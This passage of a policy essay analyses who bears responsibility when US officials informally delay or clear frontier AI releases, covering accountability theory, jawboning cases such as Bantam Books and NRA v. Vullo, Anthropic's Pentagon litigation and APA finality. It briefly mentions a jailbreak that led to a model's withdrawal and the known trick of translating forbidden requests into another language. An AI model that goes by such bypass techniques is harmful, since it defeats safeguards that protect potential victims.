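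Elhauge's distinction also does not decide whether the authority was deniable, because an honest warning, like a contrived threat, can change a company's plans through leverage and leave no record. To avoid that, the official would have to put in writing the reason for the discomfort and whether the department would act if the release went ahead. An official who was only giving advice would lose little by doing so.

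The developer's reasons for waiting also need checking. The developer may have intended to wait three weeks anyway because it was short of computing power or still fixing a bug. If so, the remark changed nothing, and a developer that cited it after the attack would be blaming the government for its own decision.

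## Who is responsible when one party asks and another acts

After an attack like the one on the hospital network, people will ask who was responsible, and they may mean several different things. Causal responsibility belongs to anyone whose conduct helped to bring the damage about. Moral responsibility means deserving blame. Accountability is an obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, and liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or suffer another penalty. A person or company can have any one of these without the other three:

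- Causal responsibility: A technician restarts a server on schedule, and the restart lets an intruder in through a flaw nobody knew about. She helped to cause the damage but did nothing wrong.
- Moral responsibility: A government tester invents his results instead of running the tests. The real tests would have found nothing either, and nobody ever catches him. He deserves blame, though for cheating rather than for the attack.
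- Accountability: A new cabinet secretary has to testify to Congress about a review that failed under her predecessor. She could lose her job, but she had no part in the failure and owes the victims no money.
- Liability: The hospital's insurer pays for the damage. It did not cause the attack, has done nothing wrong and does not have to explain the attack to anyone.

People can easily confuse legal authority, causation and blame in disputes about AI releases. The White House's July statement about GPT-5.6, for example, concerned legal authority over the release. Officials without that authority could still have helped cause a release or delay, and could deserve blame for the result.

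### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration at Utrecht University, deliberately defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor might be an official or an agency, and the forum might be a parliament, a court, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

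The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman usually can't punish an agency but can expose its mistakes, and parliament can then pressure the minister. If no consequences are possible, though, the actor is only providing information.

Under this definition, publishing documents does not make an agency accountable, because no particular forum has to examine them. Control over an agency is not enough either, because the president could order the Commerce Secretary to stop making requests to AI companies without anyone having to explain the earlier ones. When AI companies reviewed a draft of the government's testing framework, they were taking part in making policy, whereas accountability mostly comes after the fact.

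The White House's July statement to Axios also falls short of accountability. A reporter can be a forum, but an unnamed official can choose which questions to answer and faces few consequences for a bad answer. Altman, by contrast, spoke under his own name and must answer to a board, customers and courts.

Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous type because courts apply detailed standards to duties that the law formally assigns. Informal review creates few such duties. No statute requires the Commerce Secretary to examine a model before its release, so a court would struggle to identify a standard he had failed to meet.

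### The problem of many hands

A forum also has to know whom to question. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Many people were likewise involved with GPT-5.6, at the White House, CAISI, the Commerce and Treasury departments and OpenAI.

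Thompson thinks individuals are responsible more often than this suggests. In *The Problem of Many Hands* (Thompson, 2004), he holds people responsible for an outcome insofar as they cause it and do not act in ignorance or under compulsion. After a harmful release, a cabinet secretary who never read the test results would probably plead ignorance and the developer compulsion, but an inquiry could check both excuses.

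Whoever investigates the harm must decide whom to pursue. Bovens lists four options: the organization as a whole, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual according to what they did. Pursuing the person at the top is simple, but Thompson (2014) notes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that an official who "takes responsibility" typically suffers little, and that the search for others often stops there. Blaming every member equally would treat a junior evaluator who reported the danger the same as the superior who ignored the report. Judging each person by what they did takes the most work but is the fairest option.

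Responsibility is easier to assign when the failure is described precisely. Thompson's example is the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, in which a drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and caused a huge oil spill. It may be impossible to name one person who caused the environmental damage, but it is much easier to find out who neglected the usual safety precautions. Similarly, investigators of the hospital attack would get further by asking who decided to leave hospital software out of the tests.

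Thompson accepts that this method has a limit. Even after an inquiry has blamed everyone as far as it fairly can, the harm may be far greater than their individual faults combined.

Some philosophers claim that a group can cause harm for which none of its members is responsible. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that such conclusions are drawn too quickly. They also distinguish a responsibility void, in which no individual involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Informal review seems much more likely to produce fragmented responsibility than a void. For GPT-5.6, the officials who asked for the delay were at least partly responsible for it, and OpenAI was responsible for launching the product. It is unclear who is responsible for the undisclosed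 changes to the product.

### The argument that informal review leaves a gap

Someone who distrusts informal review could turn these worries into an argument:

1. Officials influence whether, when and in what form a developer releases a model.
2. Responsibility for an outcome should follow influence over it.
3. No forum can hold the officials to account for their influence.
4. Therefore, nobody bears part of the responsibility for the harm that the model causes.

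Officials influenced some releases, including GPT-5.6, but that does not always mean they influenced the harm. If a criminal used GPT-5.6 in an attack four months after its public launch, launching it two weeks earlier would probably have made no difference to the victim. The changes to the product might have mattered more. An inquiry would have to connect the officials' influence to the particular attack.

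Premise 2 is too broad. Amazon's researchers influenced what happened to Fable 5, and investors and journalists often influence AI companies, but it would be odd to hold them responsible for everything that follows. Thompson's criteria narrow the premise to people who could have foreseen the risk and were free to act differently.

In *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, Blomberg argues that one person can be fully to blame for what another freely decides to do. In Blomberg's example, Stringer wants an enemy dead. He knows that this enemy murdered the beloved of a man called Omar, who thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting him to take revenge, and Omar freely decides to kill the murderer. Blomberg argues that the two men are each fully to blame for the killing, although Stringer gave no order, made no threat and told no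 lie.

Under Anglo-American criminal law, Omar's free choice generally breaks the link between Stringer and the death. Blomberg accepts that there may be good practical reasons for this rule but thinks it is wrong as a moral principle.

Unlike Stringer, government reviewers don't want anyone to attack a hospital. Blomberg's argument is about intended wrongs, and he suggests that someone who carelessly brings about another person's wrongdoing deserves less than full blame. But if he is right, officials who carelessly encourage a dangerous release can't escape blame just because the developer made the final choice.

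Another objection to the argument is that if the developer could have refused, it may be fully responsible for what it released, leaving no gap in responsibility. A serious enough threat could weaken this objection by giving the developer an excuse of compulsion, but merely finding it awkward to refuse would not.

But someone can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. Suppose two pharmacists each check a prescription and each carelessly misses a fatal dose. Neither is less careless because the other also missed it. Similarly, the official's responsibility need not reduce the developer's, and the developer can't reduce its own by pointing to the official. Damages are different, because a court dividing them has a fixed sum to divide. Thompson makes the related point that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionate share of the compensation.

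The premise about forums is also too strong. Congress can question a cabinet secretary, an inspector general can investigate a department, and voters can punish a president. But they need facts to ask good questions, and the administration publishes very little about its reviews. Courts can demand documents, but the government's immunity may end a damages claim before they do.

The argument therefore proves less than it concludes. Officials can be morally responsible for a harmful release even when the developer is also fully responsible, but no forum is likely to make the officials answer for it. Thompson uses "responsibility" for contributing to an outcome and "accountability" for having to answer for it, and argues that the two should match. Under informal review, they match reasonably well for the developer and poorly for the officials.

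### Advice, commands and clearances

How much responsibility officials bear also depends on what they communicated. In *The Responsibility of Advisers*, Thompson (2004) criticizes the usual habit of blaming the person who made a decision that turns out badly and not the adviser. Advisers tend to say that they did not cause the decision, did not intend the result or were only doing their job, but he argues that none of these excuses alone settles whether they are responsible. An adviser who recommends a release after barely looking at the model has done something wrong, even though the developer could have ignored the advice.

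Someone who gives a command leaves the other person much less choice than someone who gives advice, and usually deserves more blame for the result. The law does not always make this distinction. An English statute of 1861, which Kaiserman (2021) quotes in *Against Accomplice Liability*, punishes anyone who counsels or procures a serious crime as if they had committed it themselves. The comparison with AI is loose because releasing a model is ordinarily legal, but the statute shows that advice can carry as much responsibility as the act itself.

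A clearance differs from both because other people may rely on it without knowing the reasons behind it. A developer can question advice that comes with test results, but a hospital that hears only that the government had no objection can't check whether the tests covered its software. The hospital may still buy the product partly because of the clearance. Officials who know that people will rely on a clearance should test carefully and explain what it covers, even if they had no legal power to stop the release.

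### Three imagined reviews

Suppose officials ask a developer to wait a month before releasing a model that is very good at finding software flaws. A water company had planned to use the model to check its control systems. In the third week of the delay, criminals use a different model to find a flaw in those systems and shut off a city's water.

An inquiry would first have to establish that the water company would have found and fixed the flaw in time. If it establishes this, the officials may bear more responsibility than the developer, even though the developer could have refused their request. The officials are like a bystander who talks a swimmer out of attempting a rescue. A company has no general duty to launch a product by a particular date, and the developer would have launched this one if nobody had interfered.

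If the officials who asked for the delay reasonably believed that an early release would help attackers more than defenders, their request was sensible, even though it turned out badly. They would owe the city an explanation but would not deserve blame. Before asking for the delay, they should have found out who would be harmed by it, set an end date and considered giving utilities early access. The developer should have told the officials what it knew about the model's defensive uses, and should have argued or refused if the request was clearly a mistake.

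In another review, officials test a model for two weeks and tell the developer they have no objection. A month after the launch, someone uses the model to break into hospital computer systems with a method the officials never tried.

The officials can plead ignorance only if competent testers would probably have missed the method too. Thompson argues that some patterns of failure are common enough for any competent official to anticipate them. A completely new technique might excuse the testers, but translating forbidden requests into another language would not, because that trick is well known. A shortage of staff or money might also excuse the testers, but not a superior who knew how limited the testing was and still gave a signal that sounded like a verdict. The officials owed the developer competent tests and a plain account of what they had left out.

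The developer owed the public the same testing it would have done without a government review. It built the model, earns money from it, and can see training records that the government may never get. If it cut back its own tests because officials were running some, the review may have made the release more dangerous. But if the developer and the government both tested as well as anyone reasonably could, neither deserves blame for the attack, though someone may still have to pay for the damage.

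The case against the officials is strongest when they find the danger and say nothing. Suppose a classified test shows that a model can disable a common hospital backup system. The agency keeps quiet because a warning would reveal its methods, or because it wants to use the technique against foreign targets. The developer, whose own tests were competent but missed the problem, hears no objection and releases the model.

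These officials can't plead ignorance. Doing nothing doesn't excuse them either, because they had taken on the job of looking for such dangers and the developer would naturally take their silence as good news. They owed the developer a warning, and could have briefed a few of its employees with security clearances or at least asked for a delay without giving the reason. An unexplained request is hard to scrutinize, but here it would have been much better than silence.

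The developer should have asked directly whether the testers had found any reason to wait. If it asked and officials misled it, it bears little or no blame for relying on the answer. If it avoided the question because it didn't want to hear the answer, it shares the blame.

Responsibility may also be spread across many people inside the agency. Thompson points out that people who know about a defect in an organization may lack the power to fix it, while those with the power may not know about it. The engineer who ran the classified test may have reported it properly, but the official who spoke to the developer may never have seen the report. Thompson would put a named person in charge of finding and correcting such weaknesses, so that investigators would know whom to question next time.

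### Why officials may prefer a vague arrangement

Officials don't always want clear roles, perhaps partly because a named person is easier to blame. Christopher Hood, a political scientist at Oxford, argues in *The Blame Game* (2010) that efforts to avoid blame shape government at every level. He describes three strategies. Officials can try to change how an event looks, for example by spinning the story or keeping a low profile. They can also give formal responsibility to someone else, or choose policies and routines that expose them to less blame.

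Much blame avoidance happens before anything has gone wrong, according to Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*. Politicians may make private deals to keep a difficult issue out of public debate. Officials who grant early parole to potentially dangerous criminals often rely on expert commissions to support their decisions. If a released prisoner commits another crime, the official can say that the experts agreed.

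CAISI's testers could give a cabinet secretary similar cover, but experts are not always reliable protection. According to Hood (2002), in *The Risk Game and the Blame Game*, politicians who choose experts from one school of thought make agreement among those experts more likely, but also make challenges from outside experts more likely. Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, made this sort of challenge to the directive on Fable 5.

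Informal requests appeal to officials who fear blame. Under a licensing system, someone would have to sign an approval for every model, including any that later helped an attacker. An official who only makes requests can delay a release without approving one. The official is also less likely to be blamed for a delay than for a harmful release, because the victims of a harmful release are easy to identify, while a water company that lacked a useful tool may never know what it missed.

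None of this proves that American officials designed the arrangement to protect themselves. Boerbaitz, in a review of *The Blame Game*, objects that it is hard to distinguish blame avoidance from an honest attempt to run an agency well. Congress has not given officials a licensing power, so even officials unconcerned with their reputations might have built something similar. The actual officials also give up some credit, because it is awkward to boast of stopping a dangerous release after insisting that the company made the decision.

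According to Boerbaitz, Hood argues that blame is not always harmful, since public accusations and counter-accusations can teach people how government works. The public learned a little this way from the July dispute over GPT-5.6, which revealed that OpenAI and the White House disagreed about what the review had been for.

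## When a request becomes coercion

OpenAI and the White House disagreed about GPT-5.6, but both described the company's cooperation as voluntary. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contrasted its situation with Anthropic's on this point. American courts don't have to accept that description. Since the 1950s, judges have considered when a government request is really an order, mostly in cases about jawboning, which is informal government pressure on private parties.

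The word "jawboning" once covered pressure of any kind. President John F. Kennedy jawboned steel companies over their prices in 1962, using the threat of antitrust investigations and lost Pentagon contracts. Lawyers now use the word mainly for pressure to suppress speech, because the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech gives the people affected grounds to sue.

### Bantam Books and the Rhode Island notices

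In 1956 Rhode Island set up a commission to combat juvenile delinquency. Its members voted on which books and magazines were unsuitable for minors, then sent booksellers notices that listed the titles and thanked them for their "cooperation" in removing the publications. The commission added that the local police chief had the same list and that the attorney general would act if booksellers did not comply. Police officers sometimes visited a few days later to ask what a bookseller had done. The commission could not prosecute anyone, but almost every bookseller removed the books, often immediately.

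Publishers sued, and the Rhode Island Supreme Court sided with the commission on the free speech claim. The court reasoned that a bookseller could ignore the notices without breaking any law, so the decision to remove a book was his own. The White House made much the same argument about GPT-5.6 in July 2026.

The US Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Justice William Brennan wrote that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. A bookseller who sold many titles lost little by dropping one, while a prosecution could ruin his reputation even if he won.

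Brennan still allowed officials to advise booksellers privately if they were genuinely trying to help them obey the law. But he found that the commission had violated the First Amendment by suppressing books through intimidation, without the safeguards of a criminal trial. He did not ask whether any of the listed books was obscene and could lawfully be banned.

### What NRA v. Vullo settled

The Supreme Court did not decide another case of this kind for about six decades, and the lower courts came to apply different tests. Genevieve Lakier, in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026), sorts their decisions into two groups. Some judges, including Judge Ferguson in his ruling on the family viewing hour, asked what the officials had intended and how their targets would have understood them. Other judges also required a threat so forceful that the target could not reasonably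 have refused.

The outcome of a case could depend on which test the court used. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, urged two credit card companies to stop processing payments for Backpage.com, a classified advertising site that he linked to sex trafficking. He had no power to prosecute the federal crimes he mentioned, and company executives denied that he had coerced them. The Seventh Circuit appeals court ruled against him in 2015 anyway, because he had intended to coerce them. In 2022 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit over threats by members of Congress to remove social media companies' legal immunity. She reasoned that individual members had no legal control over the companies.

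In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered when a regulator's request becomes coercion. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, she allegedly told one insurer privately that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped providing insurance branded by the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. She also published letters urging insurers and banks to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA.

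The Second Circuit found the letters even-handed and dismissed the NRA's claim, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly". Vullo could not punish the NRA's advocacy herself, so she could not coerce insurers into doing it for her. An offer of leniency could be as coercive as a threat. It made no difference that selling insurance isn't speech, or that the insurers had broken the law, because Vullo's alleged purpose was to suppress the NRA's message.

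Lakier reads *Vullo* as categorically barring officials from deliberately using informal power to get around the First Amendment, however weak the threat and whether or not it works. She thinks this rules out the more demanding test that many lower courts had used. But Sotomayor did not expressly overrule those courts' decisions, and she wrote that the Court was breaking no new ground. Lakier recognizes that judges therefore still have some room to apply the older test.

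The victory was also of limited use to the NRA. The justices had decided only that its allegations, if true, described a violation. In 2025 the Second Circuit gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages when earlier cases had not clearly established that their conduct was illegal.

### Murthy v. Missouri and the settlements since

The Court heard a second jawboning case in the same term but did not decide whether the government's conduct was coercive. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals had sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. The Fifth Circuit had ruled largely for them, holding in part that even polite requests from the FBI were coercive because of the agency's "inherent authority".

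In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires an injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a court can remedy. The platforms had their own policies and commercial reasons for removing posts, and had removed some before the officials contacted them. The plaintiffs could not connect particular removals to particular officials, and they failed to show that officials were likely to cause them similar injuries again.

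The plaintiffs then settled with the next administration. On March 23, 2026, they and the Justice Department agreed to a consent decree, which a judge can enforce as a court order. Particle News reported that the decree bars the Surgeon General's office and two other agencies for 10 years from threatening five platforms into suppressing protected speech. It covers only the plaintiffs' accounts. Agencies can still share information or call a post wrong, as long as they don't attach a threat.

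The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana quotes President Trump's claim that his predecessor's administration "trampled free speech rights". But DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, points out that the decree is a negotiated settlement, with no judicial finding or admission that a censorship regime existed. The Justice Department (2026) settled another suit over pressure on social media, *Berenson v. Biden*, in May. These settlements leave future courts without a ruling on how much pressure is too much.

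*Murthy* would be a serious obstacle for anyone other than OpenAI who wanted to challenge the GPT-5.6 request. For example, a security firm that wanted the model in June but was not among the roughly 20 preview customers would have to show that officials had kept it out. That could be difficult because, although OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request and objected to the process, its announcement also cited its own uncertainty about cyber risks as a reason for a phased release.

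### Applying the four factors to GPT-5.6

Courts often use four factors to distinguish persuasion from coercion. The Supreme Court discussed them in *Vullo* as a useful guide, and no single factor is decisive:

1. The official's wording and tone.
2. The official's regulatory power.
3. Whether the recipient took the message as a threat.
4. Whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

Nobody has published the wording of the request to OpenAI. Most accounts use a mild verb, usually "asked", although Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) says the administration "pushed" the company into a staggered release. Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The tone of the available evidence does not suggest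 coercion, but tone is weak evidence here because Altman will need those officials' goodwill for his next model, and the Rhode Island commission's coercive requests were also polite.

The second factor favors a finding of coercion. The two White House offices that made the request do not license or punish AI companies, but the Commerce Department can impose export controls, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick took part in the talks. The Rhode Island commission had similarly relied on the powers of the police and the attorney general. The government also seems to have exercised detailed control in practice. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer".

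It is less clear whether OpenAI took the request as a threat. According to The Information, Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. A CNN report carried by Hiru News said that OpenAI had agreed to the limits to get to a public launch. Altman may have meant that cooperating would be quicker than arguing, or that the government would block the launch if he refused.

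OpenAI's description of the arrangement as voluntary would not rule out coercion. The credit card companies in the Backpage case denied that anyone had coerced them, as did the television executives in the family viewing case, and the courts found coercion in both.

How much a company loses by complying can also suggest whether it was coerced. Lakier observes that booksellers and broadcasters give in easily because they lose little by dropping one book or song. Steel companies had much more at stake, and they raised their prices again within a year of yielding to Kennedy. An AI company that indefinitely shelved its best model would give up a great deal, so its compliance would suggest that it was afraid of something. OpenAI lost only 13 days of full sales, which a company might accept just to stay on good terms with the government.

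On the fourth factor, no report has described an official mentioning consequences. The Second Circuit has called this perhaps the most important factor, but an official can imply a threat without stating it. The argument that officials implied one here depends almost entirely on what had just happened to Anthropic.

The request came about two weeks after the Commerce Department's directive forced Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI therefore knew that the government could remove a comparable model from the market within hours, and the officials knew that OpenAI knew this, so they had no need to mention it. Under *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, judges should consider this kind of context.

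But the directive followed a jailbreak, and nobody has said that Anthropic was being punished for refusing to delay a launch. OpenAI could infer from the episode that the government might withdraw a model it considered unsafe, but not that it would punish a refusal. OpenAI had also reportedly been working with officials on its release before the directive.

The inference could also be too broad. If recent enforcement against one company turns every later request to its rivals into a threat, an agency that enforces the law could hardly ask for anything. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning about the FBI came close to that position.

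The Anthropic episode would probably get a complaint past a motion to dismiss, as the NRA's allegations did. Proving coercion at trial would probably also require a message or testimony showing that someone had used the directive as a warning.

### Is releasing a model speech?

Even a clear threat would not violate the rule in *Vullo* unless officials were trying to suppress or punish speech. Whether releasing a model counts as speech depends partly on what the developer releases.

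The strongest case is for source code, the instructions programmers write and other programmers can read. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online despite export controls. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because people use it to exchange ideas about programming. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech. It still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the government has more freedom to restrict what code does than what it expresses.

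A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds. Nobody can read them as an argument or a story. A developer that publishes its weights can argue that it is sharing research, and the government can reply that it is distributing a machine. Courts do not appear to have settled which view is correct. The developer's argument would not have helped OpenAI, because the company was not planning to publish GPT-5.6's weights or code.

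Outputs look more like speech because many of them are words that people read, but it is less clear whose speech they are. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Users may have a right to receive information even if neither the model nor its developer counts as a speaker. But a working exploit, like the DVD program, also performs a function, and the government could regulate it for that reason.

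The GPT-5.6 request restricted access to a service, which looks more like ordinary commerce than any of these, but that alone would not defeat a claim. Insurance is ordinary commerce too, and the NRA's claim survived because Vullo had allegedly used it to attack advocacy. A claim over GPT-5.6 would be harder to make because the officials were reportedly worried about what the model could do to computer systems, and nobody has suggested that they disliked its opinions. The claim would be stronger if they had asked for the model to be held back until it stopped criticizing the president.

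On the known facts, a First Amendment claim would be weak even if officials had threatened OpenAI. Their actions resemble Kennedy's pressure on the steel companies. They may have been making up for the lack of a licensing statute, but *Vullo* is about officials evading the First Amendment.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Before refusing a request, a company also needs to know whether the government may punish it for doing so. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has produced two conflicting answers.

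In the fall of 2025, the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and from other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Hegseth could not plausibly deny applying this pressure, since he had named a deadline and the consequences of missing it.

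Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The department then issued formal designations under two different statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. To prove retaliation, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

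Lin found the motive in the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". An official wrote in a department memorandum that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the government gave the company a high-level security clearance and raised no supply-chain concern. The day after the department finalized the designation, the same official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin thought this inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

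The government argued that a contract negotiation involved no speech. Lin rejected this, citing *Vullo*, because Anthropic had explained its position to the public as well as the department. She struck down the designation before her and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the department free to choose another supplier.

Four weeks later, on September 25, a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority considered it reasonable for the department to exclude a company that would not allow these uses. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down during military operations.

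On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision. For now, only one of the two designations stands.

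The courts disagreed mainly about whether the government had punished Anthropic for what it said or for what it refused to do. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026), written in March before either ruling, argued that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically punishing its speech. But it also found evidence of hostility to Anthropic's views in the officials' insults, much as Lin later did.

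This distinction would matter to a developer that had refused to delay a model. The First Amendment clearly protects its public criticism of the government, such as OpenAI's complaint that the access process should not become the default, but may not protect the refusal itself. Anthropic could also prove more than most companies could, because officials had expressed their anger in social media posts and a memorandum. A developer that lost a contract months after an awkward phone call would have much less evidence.

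### People injured because a review was too weak

All these cases concern pressure or punishment that went too far. The hospital from the earlier examples, whose network was attacked with a reviewed model, instead complains that officials should have tested more carefully or pressed the developer harder. Nobody suppressed the hospital's speech, and an order barring officials from threatening AI companies would not help its patients. These precedents might make officials more timid, since they risk a coercion claim by insisting on a delay but not by letting a dangerous model through.

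*Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) seems more promising, because it allows a court to treat a private decision as the government's own. Nursing homes in New York had decided that some Medicaid patients no longer needed such intensive care and should move to cheaper facilities. The patients sued state officials, claiming a constitutional right to proper notice and a hearing. Private nursing homes do not have to follow the Constitution, so the patients had to show that the state was responsible for the transfers.

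The Supreme Court held that it was not, even though the state regulated the homes and paid the medical bills of most of their patients. A government is normally responsible for a private decision only if it has used coercive power or provided "significant encouragement", openly or covertly, to such a degree that the law must treat the choice as the government's. Merely approving of the decision or going along with it is not enough.

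Judges have sometimes applied this standard strictly. In the 1990s, National Public Radio canceled commentaries by Mumia Abu-Jamal, a death row prisoner, after members of Congress allegedly threatened its funding. A federal court in Washington dismissed his suit in 1997. Lakier explains that the court relied on *Blum* to hold that the decision was not the government's, because the network could have resisted. The Fifth Circuit later read "significant encouragement" much more broadly in the social media case, and held the government responsible when platforms followed health officials' advice. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Murthy* without saying which reading was right.

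Under *Blum*, a request to delay a model is easier to attribute to the government than a clearance is. If officials threatened a developer until it postponed its launch, a court could treat the delay as the government's. But officials who tested the model and raised no objection only went along with what the developer already wanted to do. To attribute the release to the government, the hospital would need evidence that officials had pushed for it, perhaps to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones.

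Under *Blum*, even that evidence would show only that the decision counted as the government's. The hospital would still have to show that the decision violated its constitutional rights, and careless testing usually would not. In *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), a prisoner slipped on a pillow that a deputy had left on a staircase. The Supreme Court held that the deputy's negligence had not deprived the prisoner of anything in the constitutional sense. *Blum* also does not remove the federal government's immunity from ordinary negligence claims. The hospital doesn't need *Blum* to sue the developer, since injury law already applies to private companies.

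The Constitution also does not generally require officials to protect people from private violence. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), county social workers received repeated reports that a father was beating his young son but left the boy with him. The father eventually beat the boy so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Court held that the county had not violated the boy's rights, because his father had harmed him and the county had no constitutional duty to step in.

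Some appeals courts make an exception when officials create or increase a danger, but they usually require conduct far worse than carelessness. Officials who found a flaw in the model during a classified test and did not disclose it might come close to meeting that standard. The hospital would also have to persuade the court that their silence had left it in more danger than if they had never tested the model.

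## Whether anyone can see or challenge an informal clearance

Most people who challenge a federal agency sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 rather than the Constitution. The Act lets courts set aside agency action that is arbitrary or beyond the agency's legal powers. The hospital would not have to prove that officials had threatened anyone or violated its constitutional rights, but it would have to identify a decision that the Act covers, and officials who work through phone calls and private tests seldom make such decisions.

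### What counts as final agency action

The Act covers "agency action", which means a rule, order, license, sanction, grant of relief or something equivalent, or a failure to act. Unless another statute provides for review, the action must also be final. Without the finality requirement, companies could sue over drafts and passing remarks, and agencies would have good reason to stop talking to them.

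The Supreme Court gave the usual test for finality in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997):

1. The action must complete the agency's decision-making, so it can't be tentative or a step toward a later decision.
2. The action must determine someone's rights or obligations, or have legal consequences.

In that case, the Fish and Wildlife Service had advised the Bureau of Reclamation to keep two reservoirs high enough to protect endangered fish. Ranchers and irrigation districts that wanted the water sued. The Court held that the advice was final, even though the bureau was technically free to ignore it. Ignoring the advice would have exposed the bureau to penalties for harming the fish, which it could avoid by following the advice.

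*Sackett v. EPA* (2012) helps anyone who wants a court to judge an agency's action by its effect rather than its label. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered an Idaho couple to restore a lot that they had filled with dirt and rock to build a house. The agency refused them a hearing, and the government argued that they could not sue until the agency sued them, although they risked penalties of up to $75,000 a day in the meantime. The Supreme Court unanimously let them sue, and held that the agency's invitation to discuss the order informally did not make the order tentative.

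*Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016) concerned companies that wanted to mine peat in Minnesota. The Army Corps determined that their land contained federally protected waters. This determination did not order the companies to do anything, but the opposite finding would have prevented the Corps and the EPA from suing them for five years. The Court held that losing this protection was a legal consequence.

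Lower courts have been less willing to hear challenges from companies that receive requests. In a case the D.C. Circuit decided in 2003, Consumer Product Safety Commission staff had written to Reliable Automatic Sprinkler, a fire sprinkler maker, that they intended to find its sprinklers hazardous, and had asked for voluntary corrective action. The court held that the company could not sue, however unpleasant the letter was in practice, because the commission had not yet reached a decision with legal consequences.

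### A directive, a request, a go-ahead and silence

The June directive to Anthropic passes both parts of the *Bennett* test. The Commerce Department had made its final decision and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over the government's secrecy. From then on, Anthropic needed a license to let foreign nationals use either model, and willfully exporting without a required license is a crime.

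The request to OpenAI probably fails both parts of the *Bennett* test. Officials could say that they were still testing GPT-5.6 and had decided nothing, and that OpenAI would have broken no law by refusing. OpenAI's best reply would be that, like the bureau in *Bennett*, it could refuse only at its own peril. There is some evidence for this. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) recounts David Sacks' claim that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak in Fable 5 or withdraw the model, and that the directive came after Anthropic refused.

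But the peril in *Bennett* came from a statute that gave the advice legal weight. Refusing a White House request does not expand what the Commerce Department may lawfully do to a developer. A court that followed the sprinkler case would probably treat the risk as practical pressure, which is not enough.

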